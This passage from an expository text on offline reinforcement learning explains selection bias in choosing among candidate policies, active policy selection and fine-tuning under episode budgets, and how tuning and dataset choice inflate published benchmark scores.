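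Zitovsky and colleagues' results on the same two games fit this account. They trained their DQN candidates without a conservative penalty, and SBV ranked these fairly well, but FQE again did poorly. Two groups have therefore found evidence against FQE on these games, while the evidence on Bellman error is mixed.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Selection can also fail when every score is unbiased. Suppose 100 candidates have the same true return, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the winner's score exceeds its true return by about 0.25 on average. The same effect inflates the maximum over actions in a Bellman target, but here the maximum is over whole policies.

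The candidates in this example are all equal, so choosing among them does no harm. But the practitioner would expect an improvement of 0.25 that does not exist, and might replace a working policy because of it. If one candidate were truly better than the other 99 by 0.2, it would be selected only about a third of the time.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 0.15 for 10 candidates to 0.20 for 25 and 0.32 for 1,000. Shortening the list from 100 to 25 removes only about a fifth of the bias, while quadrupling the validation data halves it. Candidates scored on the same log also share some of their errors, which reduces the bias by half if the errors have a correlation of 0.75.

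Unequal noise makes selection worse. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, but one has a score with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1. It will have the highest score about 38% of the time, compared with 10% if the noise were equal. With importance sampling, the noisiest scores usually belong to the policies that differ most from the behavior policy, so selection is biased toward the candidates with the least support in the log.

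Economists call this overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends evaluating the final policy on held-out outcomes, reweighted as in importance sampling. This removes the selection bias for one-step decisions.

Fresh data help less if the evaluation relies on a learned model of outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that such estimates remain biased even with separate samples and separate models for optimization and evaluation. FQE probably has the same weakness, since it also relies on a learned function. If actions are missing from the log, networks fitted to different parts of it all lack data on those actions and may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

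### What a thousand tuning trials did

Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, measured this problem in a simulated one-step decision task with ten actions. They used 1,000 logged decisions for training and another 1,000 for validation. They tried 1,000 hyperparameter settings with TPE, an automatic search method that uses earlier results to choose the next setting, and scored each resulting policy on the validation data with an importance sampling estimate. The search started with the logging policy (their term for the behavior policy) as the current best and replaced the current best whenever a candidate scored higher.

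When the experiment was repeated with three logging policies, the validation score of the chosen policy kept improving in every case. With a uniformly random logging policy, the true performance also improved, but by much less than the score. With a moderately good one, the true performance hardly changed. With a nearly optimal one, the search ended with a policy substantially worse than the one it started from, despite a large improvement in the validation score.

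TPE was better at finding high scores, but random search found policies about as good for the first two logging policies and better ones for the third. TPE's samples more often had greatly overestimated scores. This is plausible because TPE looks for settings similar to those that scored well, and some of those scored well by luck.

Saito and Nomura separate the loss in true performance into three parts. The first is the gap between the highest validation score available and the chosen policy's score, which a better search can reduce to zero. The second is how much more the validation data overestimate the chosen policy than the truly best one. The third is the truly best policy's score minus the highest score available, which does not depend on the search. Suppose the best policy has a true value of 0.60 and a score of 0.58, while the chosen one has a true value of 0.50 and the highest score,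 0.75. The first part is 0 because the search found the highest score. The second is 0.27 because the chosen policy's score is 0.25 too high and the best policy's is 0.02 too low. The third is 0.58 − 0.75 = −0.17, so the total loss is 0.10.

They propose two corrections. First, the search replaces each score with a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error (about 1.28 at their default confidence level). A policy with an estimate of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.20 then scores 0.49, below the 0.56 of a policy with an estimate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.03.

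The other correction mixes each candidate with the logging policy. If the mixing share is 0.75, the mixed policy follows the logging policy three quarters of the time. Each trial in the search scores +1 if the logging policy is significantly better than the candidate, −1 if it is significantly worse, and 0 if the test is inconclusive. The share changes during the search, and a higher average score makes it larger. For example, if the share starts at 0.5 and the average score is 0.5 at the end of the search, the final share is 0.75.

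With the nearly optimal logging policy, the corrected search avoided the large drop in performance. With the moderately good policy, it made the results more stable. With the random policy, it still found much better policies but took longer. In a test of each correction with the nearly optimal logging policy, mixing improved final performance by 23.6%, while the confidence bound improved it by only 1.6%. That setting favors mixing, because imitating a nearly optimal policy works well. Still, the small effect of the bound suggests that penalizing noisy scores alone is not enough protection.

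The corrected search also found a better policy than the ordinary search did on logged data from a fashion retailer. Saito and Nomura did not test problems with many steps, but selection bias does not require a sequence of decisions, and importance sampling estimates get noisier as episodes get longer. Few offline reinforcement learning projects have the compute for 1,000 training runs, so the bias from the number of trials will usually be smaller, although checkpoints also count as candidates.

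### Checks a practitioner can run

None of these checks can prove that a ranking is right, but each can expose a ranking that deserves no trust.

1. **Evaluate the behavior policy.** The log contains its actual returns, so it is the one policy whose estimate the practitioner can verify. If held-out episodes have an average return of 10 and FQE estimates 14 for an imitation of the behavior policy, its estimates for less familiar policies are probably worse.
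2. **Look for impossible values.** If rewards are at most 1 and episodes last 20 steps, an estimate of 35 is an extrapolation error. Liu and colleagues excluded any policy whose FQE estimate exceeded the largest possible return by more than 100. A tighter limit makes sense when returns are small.
3. **Count the effective episodes.** For importance sampling, divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If one of 100 episodes has a weight of 50 and the others have weights of 0.5, the result is about 4, so the estimate is about as reliable as an average over four episodes.
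4. **Repeat the ranking.** Run the evaluation again with new random seeds and resampled trajectories. If the top five change completely, the ranking is mostly noise. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because every run may extrapolate in the same way.
5. **Plot the scores against training length and the average Q-value.** If the winner is always the least trained candidate, as with IBES on Breakout, the score may be measuring the size of the Q-values. If the winner always has the largest Q-values, it may be an overestimated policy.
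6. **Reserve some trajectories for the end.** Use them once, to compare the winner with the behavior policy. If the lower confidence bound on the difference is not above zero, the log does not justify replacing the current policy.

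## Testing in the real environment, and reading published scores

A few trials in the real environment can expose mistakes that the log cannot, because they show where a candidate's own actions lead. The simplest plan is to run the k highest-ranked candidates and keep the best one. Regret@k assumes that the trials identify the best of the k, but identifying it can take many episodes. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of attempts and another in 50%. After ten attempts each, the worse policy matches or beats the better one 24% of the time. After 50 attempts each, this happens about 2% of the time, but testing five policies then takes 250 attempts. If the total number of episodes is fixed, a longer shortlist leaves fewer episodes for each candidate, which makes the comparison noisier.

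This plan also wastes information by ignoring the off-policy estimates once the shortlist exists and by treating two nearly identical policies as unrelated.

### Active offline policy selection

Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, use both kinds of information to decide which policy to run next. Their method, A-OPS, works as follows:

1. Estimate every candidate's return with FQE, and treat the estimate as a noisy measurement of the true return.
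2. For every pair of policies, compute the average distance d between the actions they choose in a sample of logged states. Assume that their returns have a correlation of exp(−d/l), where l is a constant fitted to the data.
3. Combine the estimates and correlations in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each policy a predicted return and a standard deviation.
4. Run one episode with the policy that has the highest sum of predicted return and a multiple of its standard deviation. Update all the predictions, and repeat until the budget runs out.
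5. Deploy the policy with the highest predicted return.

The model weights each source by its precision. Suppose single-episode returns vary around a policy's true return with a standard deviation of 20, while FQE's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The FQE score then counts as much as four episodes, so a policy with an FQE score of 60 and four episodes averaging 90 gets a combined estimate of 75.

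Because of the correlations, testing one policy also changes the predictions for similar policies. Suppose two policies both have a predicted return of 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and one of them returns 90 in its first episode, which raises its predicted return to 70. The other policy's predicted return also rises without a trial, to 68 if the correlation between the two is 0.9 but only to 51 if it is 0.05.

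Step 4 favors uncertain policies. With a multiple of 1, it runs a policy predicted at 62 with a standard deviation of 15 before one predicted at 70 with a standard deviation of 5. This optimism would be dangerous if the choice relied on the log alone, but here the next episode corrects it. However, the method deliberately runs policies that may be bad. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller in the hardware stops a dangerous policy, which is reasonable for a robot arm but not for a policy that treats a patient.

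"Active Offline Policy Selection" tested A-OPS on nine simulated control tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games, with 50 candidate policies per control task and 200 per task elsewhere. Testing the policies evenly, without FQE, did worse than FQE alone at every budget tested, probably because single episodes were noisier than the FQE estimates. A-OPS overtook FQE after a few episodes. On the robot-arm tasks, its regret fell to less than half of FQE's within 100 episodes, while a version without the FQE scores still did worse than FQE.

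Modeling the similarity between policies helped in 11 of 12 comparisons and is most useful when there are many candidates. Increasing their number from 25 to 200 hardly affected A-OPS but made testing candidates evenly work much worse. Konyushkova and colleagues explain that the larger set was about as diverse as the smaller one, so the model did not need many more trials to cover it.

A-OPS also depends on the off-policy estimates it starts from. With 50 episodes, it improved on every estimator, but some, including importance sampling, were so poor that A-OPS could have done better without them.

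Konyushkova and colleagues chose among 36 policies for a real robot arm that stacks objects. FQE already ranked these very well, and A-OPS needed close to 200 evaluations of five stacking attempts each to do better. They also used the results to predict the returns of 69 checkpoints from the best policy's training run. They ran the five most promising, and all of them scored higher than the previous best policy, by 1.6% to 5.0%.

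### One budget for choosing and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a policy on new experience from the real environment, competes with testing for the same episodes. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide episodes between the two. It used 16 datasets from four simulated legged robots and trained 16 candidates on each dataset, one for every combination of four algorithms, two batch sizes and two learning rates.

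Their smaller budget was 160,000 steps, or 160 full-length episodes. Each round of fine-tuning used 10,000 steps to train one policy further and 10,000 to evaluate it, so the budget allowed eight rounds for 16 candidates.

The method starts with the candidate that has the highest off-policy estimate. After each round, it fits a time-series model to that candidate's results. The model predicts the next result from the last two and allows more uncertainty after a surprising result. The method then simulates 100 possible continuations over the remaining budget and takes the 95th percentile as an optimistic forecast. The next round goes to the candidate with the highest forecast. Untried candidates have the behavior policy's estimated return as their forecast, so the method leaves a candidate when its forecast falls below that value. At the end, it returns the policy with the best evaluation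 from any round.

In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy, and 100 is the best return that any candidate could have reached with the whole budget. That best return rises with the budget, so the score of a policy without fine-tuning falls as the budget grows.

| Strategy | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the policy with the highest off-policy estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
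| Fine-tune that policy with the whole budget | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Evaluate all 16 candidates equally and deploy the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Choose and fine-tune adaptively | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Most of the improvement came from testing. With the smaller budget, evaluating each candidate for 10,000 steps was enough to come within a point of 79.0, the best candidate's score without fine-tuning. The adaptive method added 6.5 points, and both averages had standard deviations of about 7.

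The effect of fine-tuning varied greatly between datasets. On Hopper data from a random policy, all the candidates were poor, and fine-tuning raised the chosen candidate's score from 0.6 to 57.6. On Walker2d data of medium and expert quality, it lowered the chosen candidate's score from 22.7 to 6.1.

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* also found testing much more effective than fine-tuning when the budget is small. An online agent collected the data, and implicit Q-learning then trained a policy on it. Fine-tuning this policy for 400,000 to 450,000 steps lowered the average score in almost every environment. On Hopper, the score dropped sharply at first and took up to a million steps to rise above its starting point. When the agent instead gave up 50,000 of its million steps of data collection to test checkpoints and choose one, the score rose in all 12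 environments, from 80.7 to 111.7 on Hopper.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the adaptive method to 23 datasets, including mazes and robot arms, with a budget of a million steps in rounds of 5,000. They dropped the off-policy estimates, which they judged too inaccurate, and started by fine-tuning every candidate for one round. The method then fits a straight line to each candidate's last few results to predict future ones.

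The next round goes to the candidate that needs the least luck to beat the best result so far. This is the candidate with the lowest ratio, calculated by subtracting its forecast from the best result and dividing by the forecast's uncertainty. If the best result is 80, a forecast of 76 with an uncertainty of 4 gives a ratio of 1, and a forecast of 60 with an uncertainty of 30 gives 0.67, so the less certain candidate gets the round. Taking this risk makes sense because only the best policy found counts, and a failed round does not lower its score.

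The method scored 82.3 on average. Fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate scored 64.3, and dividing the budget equally among all 16 scored 63.1. With 750,000 steps, the scores were 76.6, 63.2 and 60.8. The method did less well where candidates showed no early improvement, because it could use up the whole budget looking for one that did. With the smaller budget, fine-tuning a random candidate did better on 3 of the 12 datasets from legged robots. Changing one of the method's own settings, the number of results the line is fitted to, could lower the average score on Hopper or Ant by about 17 points.

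A million steps is a thousand full-length episodes, which is far more than most owners of a fixed log can run.

### Tuning on the test environment

Most published scores for offline reinforcement learning come from simulators, where trials are very easy to run. Researchers typically train policies under many settings, run all of them in the test environment and report the score of the best setting. The policies are trained offline, using only logged data, but choosing the setting this way requires online interaction with the environment.

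*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) points out that "offline reinforcement learning" covers several different problems. A practitioner may deploy one policy without any trials, choose among several policies using a limited number of trials before deployment, choose among them after deployment, or fine-tune one policy online. Many papers implicitly choose before deployment, but they rarely state the number of trials, which varies between studies. Their scores therefore reflect the amount of tuning as well as the algorithm.

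Some methods that learn a model of the environment use even more information from the simulator. They copy the rule for when an episode ends, such as when the robot falls, directly from the test environment's code. Jackson and colleagues kept this rule in their experiments so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, but they advise against using it in future work.

Tuning on the test environment was still common in 2026. Omi and colleagues did it openly, to study its effect. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, added a new rule for updating the policy to ReBRAC and improved its average score on four robot datasets. They tuned the new rule's settings much as ReBRAC's were tuned, and ReBRAC's published penalties differ between datasets. Similar tuning makes the comparison between the two algorithms more even, but it doesn't show how well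 either would do for a practitioner who has only the log.

### Performance as a function of the budget

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting a curve instead of a single score. The curve plots expected online performance against the online evaluation budget B, which is the number of policies that a practitioner can run in the real environment. Expected online performance at B is the average return of the best of B policies picked at random from those that the researchers trained.

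Suppose an algorithm's five policies score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A policy picked at random scores 60 on average, the best of two scores 80, and the best of three scores 90. A paper that reports only the best setting would give the algorithm a score of 100. A second algorithm whose five policies all score 70 would look worse in that paper, but it is the better choice for a practitioner who can run only one policy.

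Researchers can compute the curve from the search they have already done. If the N scores are sorted from v₁, the lowest, to v_N, the highest, the estimate is

Σ vᵢ [ (i/N)ᴮ − ((i−1)/N)ᴮ ],

where the expression in brackets is the probability that the best of B draws is vᵢ. The formula allows the same policy to be drawn twice, because it treats the N settings as a random sample from a larger range. For the five policies above and B = 3, it gives 84 instead of 90. The difference shrinks as N grows.

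Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the idea to published results for Hopper. Each entry is the expected return of the best policy, and the last column is the score a paper would usually report.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 8 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
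| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

By the usual score, CQL is clearly the best and behavior cloning is well behind. But behavior cloning is the best choice when the budget allows testing at most four policies in the real environment. CRR is better than BREMEN for small budgets but worse for budgets of eight or more.

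Algorithms with more settings to try also have an advantage in the last column, since the best of 30 policies tends to be better than the best of 12. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore gave behavior cloning, CQL and TD3+BC equal numbers of settings in a further test on simulated energy management, finance and industrial control. Behavior cloning was again competitive when the budget was small.

The curve assumes that the practitioner picks policies at random. Picking them by an offline ranking could give better or worse results for the same budget, depending on how good the ranking is. The formula above doesn't apply to ranked choices, so measuring the curve for a particular ranking method takes several complete searches. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared ranking methods this way and found that the best one depended on the budget, and that random choice could be competitive when the budget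 was small.

### Counting episodes

A budget of B policies assumes that running a policy reveals its true return. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged 100 episodes for each policy in their own experiments, which few practitioners could afford outside a simulator. Jackson and colleagues count episodes instead. Their protocol simulates a practitioner with a limited number of them:

1. Fix a range for each hyperparameter, and keep it the same for all datasets.
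2. Draw 20 settings at random from these ranges, train a policy with each, and record the returns of many episodes for every policy.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random. Let a bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones, decide which policy to run next. Each run draws one of the recorded returns.
4. After each number of runs, take the policy that the bandit estimates to be best, and record its true average return.
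5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times (500 in their experiments), and plot the average against the number of runs.

A single episode can be misleading. Suppose one policy always returns 50, and another returns 100 in a quarter of its episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 25. After one episode each, the worse policy looks better a quarter of the time. A curve of expected result against number of episodes rises more slowly when it accounts for this noise than when it assumes exact returns. A practitioner who can run 30 episodes can read the expected result from the plot.

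The protocol's simulated practitioner starts without any off-policy estimates, so someone with a good offline ranking would probably score above the curve. The hyperparameter ranges in Jackson and colleagues' comparison came from each algorithm's original paper. Researchers probably chose many of these ranges after running policies on the same benchmarks, so the results still reflect some of that tuning.

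### Which datasets a benchmark includes

Rankings also depend on the choice of datasets. Omi and colleagues found that the imitation method ACT was best overall on their 57 continuous-control datasets. They then drew 2,000 random subsets of each of several sizes and checked how often another algorithm came first on both of their summary measures, the interquartile mean and the average shortfall from the performance of the policy that produced the data.

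| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

Benchmarks of 10 to 15 datasets are common. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms in the study, used 12 for continuous control. A subset can favor one algorithm by accident, but researchers could also choose a favorable subset. Omi and colleagues searched their subsets and found that ACT won by a clear margin on a subset of 12 datasets, Decision Transformer on one of 10, and BCQ on another of 12.

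Jackson and colleagues found that most of the methods they considered had been evaluated only on simulated locomotion and robotic-hand tasks. They recommend starting with nine datasets that also include maze and kitchen tasks. This set is more varied, but nine datasets are too few for a stable ranking by Omi and colleagues' measure.

Algorithm rankings also depend on the source of the data. Omi and colleagues grouped the 57 datasets by source, such as humans, scripted controllers or agents trained by reinforcement learning. They compared the groups' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was about 0.17, so two groups' rankings agreed on only about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Random groups of the same sizes reached 0.26, or 63% agreement. ACT led on human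 data, BCQ on scripted data and implicit Q-learning on data from trained agents.

### Questions to ask of a reported score

- How did the researchers choose the settings? If they ran policies in the test environment, the score is probably higher than a practitioner could achieve by selecting from the log. Settings carried over from other tasks give a more realistic figure.
- How many policies did they run, and for how many episodes each? Without these numbers, a reader can't tell whether a score of 90 is typical of the algorithm or the best of 50 attempts. The numbers should also be equal for all the algorithms in the comparison.
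- Is the score from the last checkpoint or the best one? Picking the best checkpoint uses trials too, and these belong in the count.
- Did the researchers run the competing algorithms themselves? Omi and colleagues note that papers sometimes copy scores from earlier work that used a different version of the environment. Tuning can also reverse an order. In their comparison on 49 datasets, implicit Q-learning overtook BCQ only after tuning.
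- How many datasets did the comparison include, and who produced them? A lead on a dozen datasets from trained agents is weak evidence about a log that nurses or bus drivers produced. Only 7 of Omi and colleagues' 57 continuous-control datasets came from people.
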